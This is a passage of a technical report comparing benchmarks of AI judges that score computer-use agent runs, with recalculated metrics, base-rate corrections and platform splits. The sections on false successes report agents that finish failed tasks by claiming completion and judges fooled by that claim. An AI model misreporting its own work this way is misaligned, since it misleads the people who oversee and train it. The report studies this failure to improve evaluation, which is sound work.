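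The benchmark reports precision, negative predictive value (NPV), recall and fail recall. Lin and colleagues call the first two "reward reliability" and the last two "sample efficiency". They rank reliability higher because wrong rewards damage training.

| Judge | Precision | NPV | Recall | Fail recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
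| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 76.8% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| *SEAgent*'s judge | 70.0% | 52.2% | 20.1% | 91.0% | 54.8% |

GLM-4.5V was the best of the seven vision-language models tested. Under the strict prompt, the model must judge success, look for redundant steps and the first mistake, and treat a missing confirmation screen as an error. Under the lenient prompt, it must judge only whether the final state satisfies the task. Switching from the strict prompt to the lenient one raises NPV by 13 points and lowers precision by 6 points, while accuracy hardly changes. A developer who filters runs for fine-tuning would prefer the strict prompt, and one who worries about punishing good runs would prefer the lenient one.

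*SEAgent*'s judge shows why precision should be read alongside other metrics. Its 70% precision matches the best figure among Lù and colleagues' judges, and accepting every run in its test set would give only 51%. But it accepted just 40 runs and missed 111 of the 139 successes. Its NPV of 52% is barely above the 49% of runs that failed, so its rejections provide almost no information. Lin and colleagues blame its training data, which came from only 43 tasks in the Chrome browser.

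### Judges that abstain

To make verdicts more reliable, Lin and colleagues give a run a verdict only when three judges agree on it. The judges are GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V with the lenient prompt, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with the strict prompt.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, this unanimous vote has 89.8% precision and 93.3% NPV, both well above those of any single judge. The ICML 2026 version revises the precision to 88.0% and the NPV to 95.3%. The October version also reports a recall of 56.8%, a fail recall of 63.2% and an accuracy of 59.9%. The counts behind the ratios explain why these three figures are so much lower than the precision and NPV.

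| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 79 | 9 | 88 |
| All three reject | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| No verdict | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| **Total** | 139 | 133 | 272 |

The vote gives a verdict on 178 of the 272 runs, a *coverage* of 65%, and 163 of those verdicts are right. The published accuracy of 60% is 163/272, which counts every abstention as an error. Excluding abstentions raises accuracy to 163/178 (92%) and recall from 79/139 (57%) to 79/85 (93%). Precision and NPV are the same either way because they are calculated only from runs with a verdict.

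The two conventions can rank judges in opposite orders. The next table shows the same recount for three unanimous votes and the single judge they build on.

| Who must agree | Coverage | Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Accuracy on judged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt, once | 100% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| The same judge, run twice | 85% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strict prompt | 75% | 65.4% | 86.8% |
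| Both of these, plus GLM-4.5V with the lenient prompt | 65% | 59.9% | 91.6% |

The last vote is the worst judge in the table when abstentions count as errors and the best when they are left out. Both columns are correct, but they are hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of runs the judge gives a verdict on.

Leaving out abstentions also makes a judge look more accurate, because it removes the hardest runs. A majority vote of the same three judges classifies every run and is right on 226. It matches the unanimous vote whenever all three agree, so it must be right on only 63 of the 94 disputed runs, or 67%. Discarding those 94 runs may remove good training examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say they haven't tried the unanimous vote in reinforcement learning.

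Unanimity doesn't rule out shared mistakes either. All three judges were wrong together on 15 runs.

### Recall and fail recall across 27 judges

The largest comparison of judges for computer-use agents is OSReward, published in July 2026. Sun and colleagues collected new runs because flaws in old ones could be mistaken for the judge's errors. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators removed the ambiguous or impossible ones. Agents from four model families attempted the remaining 800 or so. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 runs, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. They cover websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and some are 100 steps long.

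All 27 judges received the same prompt and the same kind of input. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and split it into recall and fail recall to show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. They also report balanced accuracy, which the uneven mix of successes and failures cannot inflate. The table covers 12 of the judges. Each cell gives the percentage on the full set, then on a hard subset described below.

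| Judge | Accuracy (full / hard) | Recall (full / hard) | Fail recall (full / hard) | Balanced accuracy (full / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 / 69.7 | 91.1 / 69.8 | 88.9 / 69.7 | 90.0 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 / 67.3 | 91.8 / 66.3 | 87.8 / 67.7 | 89.8 / 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5 / 67.3 | 92.7 / 72.1 | 87.7 / 65.2 | 90.2 / 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 / 61.6 | 90.2 / 61.6 | 86.2 / 61.6 | 88.2 / 61.6 |
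| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 / 59.2 | 97.5 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 45.5 | 88.9 / 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 / 58.1 | 86.8 / 43.0 | 87.9 / 64.6 | 87.4 / 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 / 57.0 | 96.6 / 86.0 | 79.8 / 44.4 | 88.2 / 65.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 / 54.8 | 95.5 / 83.7 | 79.2 / 42.1 | 87.3 / 62.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 / 59.5 | 80.9 / 47.7 | 87.2 / 64.6 | 84.0 / 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 / 63.0 | 73.0 / 30.2 | 92.2 / 77.3 | 82.6 / 53.8 |
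| GPT-4o | 81.0 / 39.4 | 96.8 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 17.2 | 82.9 / 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 / 31.1 | 99.8 / 98.8 | 46.3 / 1.5 | 73.0 / 50.2 |

Most judges are lenient. Of the 27, 23 have higher recall than fail recall. On average they reject about 7% of the successes but accept 23% of the failures. Qwen3-VL-30B is an extreme case. It accepts almost every success and more than half of the failures, so only about 59% of the runs it accepts are successes, compared with 43% of all runs.

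Sun and colleagues also used a strong model to sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people checked its labels. Two thirds of all errors came from accepting an incomplete task. They report that this was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes, but that doesn't fit GPT-5.2's recalls on the full set. Those recalls imply about 119 rejected successes and 45 accepted failures. False acceptances of every kind are therefore only 27% of its errors, so leniency is very common among judges but not universal.

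### Why judges believe the agent

Many of the failed runs that judges accept are false successes, in which the agent ends by claiming that it completed the task. Sun and colleagues reran 12 of the judges, changing one part of the input at a time, to find out what affected the verdicts.

Changing the screenshots made little difference. Replacing the last five with the last three, or with the first one and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed individual judges' accuracy by two or three points, in no consistent direction.

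Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The accuracy drop was several times larger on websites, where the last few screenshots may not show the text that an agent typed. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Rerunning a judge on identical input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of verdicts. The screenshot changes altered 5–7%, so they had no more effect than chance variation.

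Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident false claim fools them. Lù and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their GPT-4o mini judge had 60.7% precision without any view of the final page, 61.5% with the accessibility tree, and 64.5% with the screenshot. On OSReward's hard subset, judges also caught planning failures, which show up in the text, more easily than perception failures, which can be detected only from the screen.

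Judges' accuracy fell when the text was missing, which shows that they rely on the text and that it helps on the whole. But the tests don't isolate the effect of a false claim. A more direct test would remove only the agent's closing claim and measure whether recall on failed runs rises.

Sun and colleagues had little success with simpler remedies. Longer reasoning helped weak judges by a few points but barely helped the best ones. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, because judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote doesn't show which one.

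### The hard subset

The best judge reaches 90% accuracy partly because many runs are easy to classify. OSReward-Hard contains 284 difficult runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Sun and colleagues deliberately included more failures (198) than successes (86).

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest accuracy on this subset, 69.7%. Answering "fail" every time would give the same accuracy, because 198 of the 284 runs are labeled as failures. The other 26 judges are less accurate, and the average is 52%.

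On the hard subset, Opus 4.8 is still a better judge than one that always rejects, because it finds 60 of the 86 successes. But it also accepts 60 of the 198 failures, so its precision is 50%, compared with about 86% on the full set. If a developer trained a model only on the accepted runs from the hard subset, half of the training runs would be failures.

Sun and colleagues picked the runs for their difficulty, so these figures don't estimate how judges perform in ordinary use. The hard subset is mainly useful for distinguishing judges that look alike on the full set. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within a point of each other in both accuracy and balanced accuracy on the full set, but on the hard subset Sonnet accepts more than half of the failures and Gemini rejects more than a third of the successes.

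### When accuracy and balanced accuracy disagree

Several pairs of judges swap places when the metric changes.

| Set | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Claude Opus 4.8 (89.7% to 89.5%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (90.2% to 90.0%) |
| Full | GPT-5 (87.4% to 87.0%) | Gemini 3 Flash (88.2% to 87.4%) |
| Full | GPT-5.2 (83.9% to 81.0%) | GPT-4o (82.9% to 82.6%) |
| Hard | GPT-5.2 (63.0% to 59.2%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (68.1% to 53.8%) |

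With $b$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $S$ for fail recall, as before, the gap between the two metrics is

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{balanced accuracy} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - b\right)(S - R)$$

When the share of successful runs, $b$, is below one half, accuracy favours strict judges, whose fail recall is higher than their recall. The effect is small on the full set, where $\tfrac{1}{2} - b$ is 0.07, but almost three times as large on the hard subset, where it is 0.20. There, GPT-5.2's accuracy is 24 points higher than GPT-4o's, but their balanced accuracies are 53.8% and 53.9%, not much better than guessing. GPT-5.2 has the higher accuracy because it rejects most runs and 70% of them failed, while GPT-4o accepts most runs.

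The two Claude models are too close to rank. Their accuracy differs by about two runs, and the difference seems to come from missing verdicts. When a judge fails to score a run, Sun and colleagues count it as an error in accuracy but leave it out of recall and fail recall. The published recalls imply an accuracy of just under 90% for both models.

The same effect complicates claims of improvement. Sun and colleagues trained an open judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, first on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on and then on false successes. On the hard subset, its accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%, because fail recall rose from 14% to 58% while recall on successes fell from 98% to 66%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the model becoming stricter on a set made up mainly of failures. The improvement is clearer on the full set, where balanced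 accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3%. Judging the full set with OS-Shepherd-9B costs about $1.36, compared with about $100 with Opus 4.8.

In OSReward, annotators also rated how closely the actions in each successful run served the user's intent. They used two ratings, and 380 of the 439 were the higher one. A judge that always gave the higher rating would be right 87% of the time, so Sun and colleagues use the mean of the recalls for the two ratings instead of accuracy. The constant judge scores 50% on this measure, and GPT-5.5, the best judge in their comparison, scored 58.7%.

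### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, treat the judge as another human annotator. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes success criteria from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, checks for unrequested side effects and decides whether the user's goal was met.

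They tested it in April 2026 on 246 runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of these and Browserbase's annotators labelled 106. Each run has one label for how well the agent worked, allowing for obstacles outside its control, and another for whether it achieved the goal. The table covers the second label, which matches this report's definition of success. WebVoyager and WebJudge are older judges that the team also tested with a newer model.

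| Judge | Kappa, in-house | Recall | False positive rate | Kappa, Browserbase | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 76% | 45% | 0.13 | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 56% | 10% | 0.36 | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 67% | 22% | 0.26 | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 43% | 7% | 0.31 | 71% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 68% | 1% | 0.58 | 69% | 8% |

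The main metric is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Rosset and colleagues say that their judge agrees with people about as often as people agree among themselves, because the judge's kappa with human labels was 0.58 and two Browserbase annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the annotators had seen its reasoning before they gave those labels. With the labels they gave before seeing it, the judge's kappa was 0.39.

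Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. On the in-house runs, WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 and WebJudge with o4-mini have almost the same kappa, but WebJudge's false positive rate, the share of failed runs it accepts, is more than twice as high. The team therefore also reports both error rates. When they had an AI agent tune the judge's prompts, they told it to maximize kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the agent undid any change that did.

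Switching the WebVoyager judge to the newer GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the in-house runs from 45% to 10%, but its recall fell from 76% to 56%. The judge became much stricter, and only part of the change came from getting better at telling successful runs from failed ones. The Universal Verifier, using the same model, has higher recall than WebVoyager and a lower false positive rate on those runs, so its advantage there must come from how it uses the model.

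Rosset and colleagues describe the judge's false positive rate as near zero. Its precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, was about 99% on the in-house runs but just over 60% on the Browserbase runs. The published ratios imply that about 81 of the 140 in-house runs succeeded, compared with only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs. The judge accepted roughly 12 of those 17 successes and 7 of the 89 Browserbase failures.

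### What cannot be compared

Judges' scores from 2025 and 2026 can't be compared directly to measure progress, because they use different metrics and test sets. The 2025 judges scored below 70% precision on a set where 27% of runs succeeded, while the 2026 judges reached 90% accuracy on a set where 43% did. The next table puts one judge from each benchmark on the same scale. Its last column uses Bayes' rule to estimate each judge's precision if 27% of runs succeeded in every benchmark and the judge's recall and fail recall stayed the same.

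| Benchmark and judge | Base rate | Recall | Fail recall | Precision | Precision at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o | 27% | 83% | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| CUARewardBench, GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 51% | 93% | 71% | 77% | 54% |
| OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 76% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house runs | 58% | 68% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase runs | 16% | 69% | 92% | 62% | 76% |

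GLM-4.5V has higher precision than GPT-4o in the published results but much lower precision at a common base rate. Opus 4.8 has higher precision than GPT-4o in both cases, but adjusting to a common base rate reduces its lead from 16 points to 6.

The headline metrics alone were not enough to produce the table. Lù and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, but F1 follows from the other two, and together they don't determine fail recall. Calculating it also requires the count of successes that Rosset and colleagues published a year later. *SEAgent* uses precision and NPV. Without the base rate or the share of runs accepted, the same two values could describe a judge that finds most successes or one that finds very few. Kappa can't be converted into any of the other ratios without more information, and it also changes with the base rate.

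Converting the metrics doesn't make the benchmarks equivalent, because their runs, prompts and rules for success also differ. GPT-4o served as a judge in both AgentRewardBench and OSReward, with fail recalls of about 86% and 69%. Its balanced accuracy was similar, at about 85% and 83%, so the main difference is that it was far more lenient in OSReward. The published figures can't show whether the prompt, the screenshots or the tasks caused this difference.

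## Results split by platform, application and task

Two judges with the same average score on a test set can make very different mistakes, so some benchmarks also report scores by platform, application or type of failure. These splits help to locate a judge's mistakes, but they are easy to misread because runs on two platforms usually differ in more than the platform. For example, different agents may have produced them, or the runs on one platform may be longer or succeed more often.

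### Four groups in one benchmark

Song and colleagues built a judge called ExeVRM, whose input is the instruction and a video of the screen with one frame per step. They fine-tuned it from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL. In March 2026 they tested both sizes of ExeVRM, along with general-purpose models, on 789 runs in four groups of about 200. About half the runs in each group succeeded.

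The table compares the larger ExeVRM with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives precision $P$ and recall $R$ but no false positive rate. When successes and failures are equally common, the false positive rate is $R(1/P - 1)$.

| Group | Gemini 2.5 Pro: precision | Recall | False positive rate | ExeVRM 8B: precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, runs by agents | 85.6% | 82.8% | 14% | 85.9% | 77.7% | 13% |
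| Ubuntu, runs by people | 82.2% | 37.0% | 8% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 16% |
| Mac and Windows | 83.9% | 47.0% | 9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 16% |
| Android | 81.6% | 62.0% | 14% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 28% |
| All | 83.5% | 56.7% | 11% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 18% |

Gemini's precision varies little between groups, but its recall ranges from 37% to 83%, so the overall recall of 56.7% is a poor guide to most of them. At a fixed base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, and it stays level because the two mostly fall together. On the Ubuntu runs by people, Gemini accepts a smaller share of both successes and failures. A developer who filtered those runs with Gemini would get a fairly clean set but lose almost two thirds of the successful runs, a loss that precision does not measure.

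ExeVRM 8B has nearly the same accuracy on Android (83.5%) as on the Ubuntu agent runs (82.5%), but it makes different errors. It classifies more of the failed runs as successful on Android (28%, compared with 13% on Ubuntu) and more of the successful runs as failed on Ubuntu (22%, compared with 5% on Android).

At least two cells of the table in the first version of the paper can't be right. Overall accuracy has to lie between the lowest and the highest group accuracy. LLaVA-Next-Video, an older open model, scores between 48.5% and 50.8% in the four groups, which imply an overall accuracy of 49.4%, but the table gives 13.6%. For GPT-5.2 on Mac and Windows, the table gives a recall of 68.7%, but an accuracy of 74.5% and a precision of 88.9% imply a recall of 56% in a balanced group. The lower value also fits the model's overall recall much better.

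### Platform or origin of the runs

The four groups differ in where their runs came from as well as in platform, so ExeVRM's result on Android doesn't necessarily show that phone screens are hard for it.

The Ubuntu agent group consists of 200 attempts at only ten OSWorld tasks (189 remained after the team removed unsolvable ones). OSWorld's scripts supplied the labels. The other three groups come from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, two collections of agent training data that contain mostly successful runs, so Song and colleagues had to create failures. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and asked for a different instruction that would be plausible on the same screens but that the run did not fulfil. The run then counts as a failed attempt at the new instruction. People checked these pairs and kept only the good ones.

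Such a failure contains no mistake by whoever was using the computer, and the judge only has to notice that the run was for a different task. An agent that fails in OSWorld has usually attempted the right task, and it may have come close or claimed success. The successes also differ, since a run in the demonstration groups counts as one largely because someone recorded it as a demonstration. If that person left the task slightly unfinished, a strict judge that noticed would be marked wrong.

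The benchmark includes a partial test of whether platform matters, because two of its groups use the same operating system.

| Judge | Recall, Ubuntu runs by agents | Recall, Ubuntu runs by people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% | 59.0% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| ExeVRM 8B | 77.7% | 84.0% |

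Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall differs by 46 points between two sets of Ubuntu runs, but by only 25 points across the three demonstration groups, which cover all the platforms. The origin of the runs therefore seems to matter more than the platform. ExeVRM is the only judge in this table that does better on the runs by people, likely because it was trained on runs from the same collections, with failures made in the same way.

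Fine-tuning also improved ExeVRM 8B least on the runs by agents, which are the most like those a reward model would judge in practice. Accuracy rose over the base model by 22.5 points on Mac and Windows, 19 on Android, 15 on the Ubuntu runs by people and 11 on the runs by agents. For the 4B version, the gain on agent runs was less than 2 points. On these runs, Seed-2.0 Pro (85.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.6%) are more accurate than ExeVRM 8B, and GPT-5.2 ties with it, although Song and colleagues write that ExeVRM 8B leads its baselines in every setting.

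This ranking is weak evidence because it covers only ten tasks. Each task has about 19 runs, so a judge that consistently misclassified the runs for one task would lose around ten points of accuracy. One ambiguous instruction could also move a judge up or down a place.

ExeVRM has a reported weakness on long agent runs. An agent may click several neighbouring spreadsheet cells before it finds the right one, and ExeVRM can mistake this trial and error for failure even when the final result is correct. This is consistent with its 78% recall on the agent runs, the lowest of its four groups.

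The cause of the Android result is unclear because only ScaleCUA includes Android, so this benchmark can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the collection. ExeVRM may have trouble with phone screens, or GPT-5.2 may have written subtler mismatches for them. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same tasks on two platforms and compare a judge's recall and fail recall between the platforms.

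### How groups combine

An overall metric is a weighted mean of the group values, but the weights depend on the metric:

| Metric | Weight of a group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | its share of all runs |
| Recall | its share of the successes |
| Fail recall | its share of the failures |
| Precision | its share of the runs the judge accepts |
| NPV | its share of the runs the judge rejects |

Each group's weight in overall accuracy, recall and fail recall depends only on the test set, but its weight in overall precision and NPV also depends on the judge's verdicts. In ExeVR-Bench, the benchmark of Song and colleagues, the Ubuntu agent group makes up 24% of all runs but 34% of the runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. Gemini's overall precision is therefore weighted towards the group whose runs it accepts most often.

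One judge can have higher precision than another in every group but lower precision overall. This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, the reversal of a comparison when groups are pooled. It cannot happen with accuracy if both judges read the same runs.

Suppose two judges read the same 200 runs. 80 of the 100 attempts at easy tasks succeeded, as did 10 of the 100 attempts at hard tasks. Each cell shows how many of the accepted runs had succeeded.

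| Tasks | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38 of 40 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All | 46 of 60 (77%) | 73 of 84 (87%) |

Judge A is more precise than Judge B on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall precision is ten points lower. A third of the runs Judge A accepts come from hard tasks, compared with only 5% for Judge B. Successes are rare on hard tasks, so any judge will have lower precision there.

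The pooled figure correctly shows that a developer who fine-tunes on every run Judge B accepts will have a cleaner training set, with 13% failures instead of 23%. But that set will contain only one successful run on a hard task, while Judge A's will contain eight. If the agent already handles the easy tasks, Judge A's set is probably more useful. This advantage shows up in recall on hard tasks, which is 80% for A and 10% for B, but not in the pooled or separate precisions.

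Overall accuracy can also reverse the order of two judges if they read different mixes of runs. This happens most easily when a developer monitors one judge over time. Suppose that in spring 70% of the runs come from phones and 30% from desktops, and the judge is right on 92% of the phone runs and 75% of the desktop runs. Its overall accuracy is 86.9%. By autumn an updated judge is right on 94% of the phone runs and 78% of the desktop runs, but only 30% of the runs now come from phones. Overall accuracy has dropped to 82.8%, although the judge improved on both platforms.

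Reweighting the autumn results to the spring mix separates the two effects. The autumn judge would then have an accuracy of 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 78% = 89.2%, so the change in the judge raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and the change in the mix lowered it by 6.4.

The same calculation can estimate the error rate for a particular product. ExeVRM 8B's overall false positive rate is 18%, but the rate estimated from the group figures is about 25% for a product where 80% of the failures occur on Android and the rest are like the Ubuntu agent runs. This estimate assumes that the product's failures resemble those in the benchmark, which is doubtful where the benchmark's failures were made by rewriting instructions.

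### Precision at a common base rate

Reweighting accuracy by platform still leaves the base rate mixed in, because each platform has its own. To restate a precision $P$, measured at base rate $b$, at another base rate $b'$, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Another table by Song and colleagues needs the same correction. It compares ExeVRM with ordinary Qwen3-VL models prompted to judge runs from screenshots, both on the Ubuntu runs performed by people and on the Mac and Windows runs. The table reports accuracy, precision and recall, which together determine the base rate.

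The scores for all eight screenshot judges imply that about 75% of the Mac and Windows runs and about 45% of the Ubuntu runs succeeded. The scores in the ExeVRM rows imply 50% for both groups. The team apparently scored the two kinds of judge on different runs or with different labels, but the paper doesn't mention a difference.

The next table restates the 4B results at a base rate of 50%.

| What the judge sees | Ubuntu, published | Mac and Windows, published | Ubuntu, at 50% | Mac and Windows, at 50% |
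|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and a list of actions | 53.3% | 84.0% | 58% | 63% |
| First and last screenshots, detailed actions | 52.1% | 87.1% | 57% | 69% |
| Every screenshot, strict prompt | 44.6% | 84.1% | 49% | 63% |
| Every screenshot, lenient prompt | 42.5% | 81.4% | 47% | 59% |
| Video (ExeVRM 4B) | 82.9% | 87.7% | 83% | 88% |

The screenshot judges' published precision is 31 to 40 points higher on Mac and Windows than on Ubuntu. At a common base rate the gap is 5 to 14 points, so most of the published gap comes from the larger share of successful runs on Mac and Windows. On those two platforms, the judge that sees the first and last screenshots has a published precision of 87.1%, close to ExeVRM's 87.7%, but at the common base rate it is almost 20 points lower.

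Song and colleagues conclude from this table that dense video works better than sparse screenshots. However, unlike the screenshot judges, ExeVRM was also fine-tuned. The paper's main results include the ordinary Qwen3-VL models given the same videos, so one can compare the inputs without the effect of fine-tuning. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which don't depend on the base rate.

| Judge and input | Ubuntu, runs by people | Mac and Windows |
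|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, last screenshot and actions | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, first and last screenshots, detailed actions | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, video | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| ExeVRM 4B, video | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, last screenshot and actions | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, first and last screenshots, detailed actions | 59% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, video | 69% | 66.5% |
| ExeVRM 8B, video | 84% | 89% |

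Video beats the screenshots in three of the four comparisons, but on Mac and Windows the 8B model scores nearly ten points higher with two screenshots and a detailed list of actions. Video probably helps, though less consistently than the published table suggests. Fine-tuning accounts for a large part of ExeVRM's lead. If the two kinds of judge were tested on different runs, even these comparisons are approximate.

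Precision on a balanced benchmark is also a poor estimate of precision in use, where successful runs may be rarer. Of the 23,000 OSWorld runs that Song and colleagues collected for training, only 32% succeeded. At that success rate, ExeVRM 8B's precision would fall from 86% to 74% on runs like those in the Ubuntu agent group and from 77% to 61% on runs like those in the Android group.

Base rates of success can vary within a platform, so a developer can't infer the rate from the platform alone. In the data Sun and colleagues used to train OS-Shepherd, their open judge, 45% of web runs were judged successful in the large collection they made themselves and 73% in a smaller one. For Ubuntu, the share ranged from 59% for scientific software to 78% for a reused public collection. Judges gave these verdicts, so the shares are only estimates of the true base rates. A judge with 90% recall and a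 15% false positive rate would have a precision of 83% at a base rate of 45% and 96% at a base rate of 78%.

Restating changes only the proportion of successes, so it can't correct for failures that are harder to recognise in one set than in the other.

### Platforms in OSReward and in older benchmarks

OSReward gives stronger evidence about platforms than ExeVR-Bench because its failures are real agent failures and people labelled every run. On its hard subset, judges are on average least accurate on Windows and most accurate on mobile.

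Sun and colleagues then tested their judges on runs from three older benchmarks: AndroidWorld for phones, WebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktops. The gold labels came from each benchmark's own rule-based verifiers, and the team considered about 90% agreement necessary for a judge to replace a verifier. The best judges came close to that on AndroidWorld, fell about 6 points short on WebArena and fell well short on OSWorld. In an earlier pilot on OSWorld, even the best judge disagreed with the verifiers on roughly a quarter of the runs. Every judge agreed with the verifiers most on AndroidWorld, less on WebArena and least on OSWorld. Some of the disagreement comes from verifier errors, so the judges' true accuracy is likely to be somewhat higher.

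Mobile is the easiest platform to judge in runs from two sources. It has no such advantage in ExeVR-Bench, where the four proprietary models score between 73.5% and 78% on Android and between 69% and 81% on Mac and Windows.

Mobile runs may be easier to judge for reasons other than the platform. In OSReward, a mobile run often takes around a dozen steps, while some desktop runs take a hundred, so the last five screenshots cover much of a typical mobile run but very little of the longest desktop runs. The agents also differ, since Gemini and Qwen models produced all the mobile runs, while the full benchmark also includes runs by Claude and Kimi. The platform ranking is a useful warning for anyone judging long desktop runs, but it doesn't show that a short Windows task would be hard to judge.

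The base rate of success can also change which judge appears better, as the three older benchmarks show. In this comparison, most of the OSWorld and AndroidWorld runs had succeeded, but most of the WebArena runs had failed. A judge that accepts nearly every run therefore does reasonably well on the first two benchmarks and badly on WebArena. Qwen3.5-9B, the model from which Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B, scored lower on WebArena than a judge that always answers "fail".

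The model's results on OSReward make this unsurprising. There it had 98.9% recall and 59.9% fail recall. As before, a judge does worse than always answering "fail" when its precision is below 50%, which happens when

$$\frac{b}{1-b} < \frac{1-S}{R} = \frac{0.401}{0.989} \approx 0.41$$

Here $S$ is fail recall. The condition holds for any base rate below about 29%. A judge with the same tendencies on two benchmarks would therefore look useful on one and worse than useless on the other.

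OS-Shepherd-9B did much better on WebArena. It also caught far more failures on OSWorld and AndroidWorld than the general Qwen models did, but accepted somewhat fewer successes elsewhere. Sun and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat, so it mainly became stricter, as it did on OSReward's hard subset. That is still useful to developers who worry about rewarding false successes.

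### Longer runs

Studying run length within one benchmark removes differences between platforms. Sun and colleagues pooled eight judges' verdicts on OSWorld and found that accuracy falls from 76% to 57% beyond 16 steps, while their reported false positive rate rises from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the judges' input, because the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that an agent completed a long task.

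The published false acceptance rates, 20% for shorter runs and 37% for longer ones, are probably shares of all runs rather than the usual shares of failed runs. The same analysis reports that 88% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. If half of the shorter runs had failed and the judges accepted 20% of those failures, false acceptances would make up only 10 of the 24 percentage points of error. Shares of all runs fit much better, since false acceptances would then make up 20 of the 24 points on shorter runs and 37 of the 43 on longer ones. In that case, the judges accepted considerably more than 20% and 37% of the failed runs.

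The fall in accuracy may also exaggerate how much harder long runs are to judge. In OSReward, failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones because an agent that is stuck keeps trying. If OSWorld is similar, long runs fail more often, and a lenient judge will make more mistakes on them even if length itself doesn't make a run harder to judge. For example, a judge with 95% recall and 60% fail recall is right 84.5% of the time when 70% of runs succeeded, but only 70.5% when 30% did.

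Reporting recall and fail recall separately for short and long runs would show why accuracy drops. If fail recall is the same in both groups, the drop comes from the mix of successful and failed runs. If fail recall is lower for long runs, missing screenshots become a much more convincing explanation. Even then, giving the judge more screenshots might not help, since OSReward tested up to sixteen and found no consistent improvement.

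### Kinds of failure

Annotators in OSReward gave each failed run one or more labels for what went wrong:

- *Reasoning and planning.* The agent understood the screen but chose a bad plan, lacked knowledge of the software, stopped too early or repeated itself.
- *Action.* The agent had the right target but clicked in the wrong place or pressed the wrong key.
- *Perception.* The agent misread the screen, for instance by overlooking an error message.
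- *Memory.* The agent lost or contradicted something it had learned earlier in the run.

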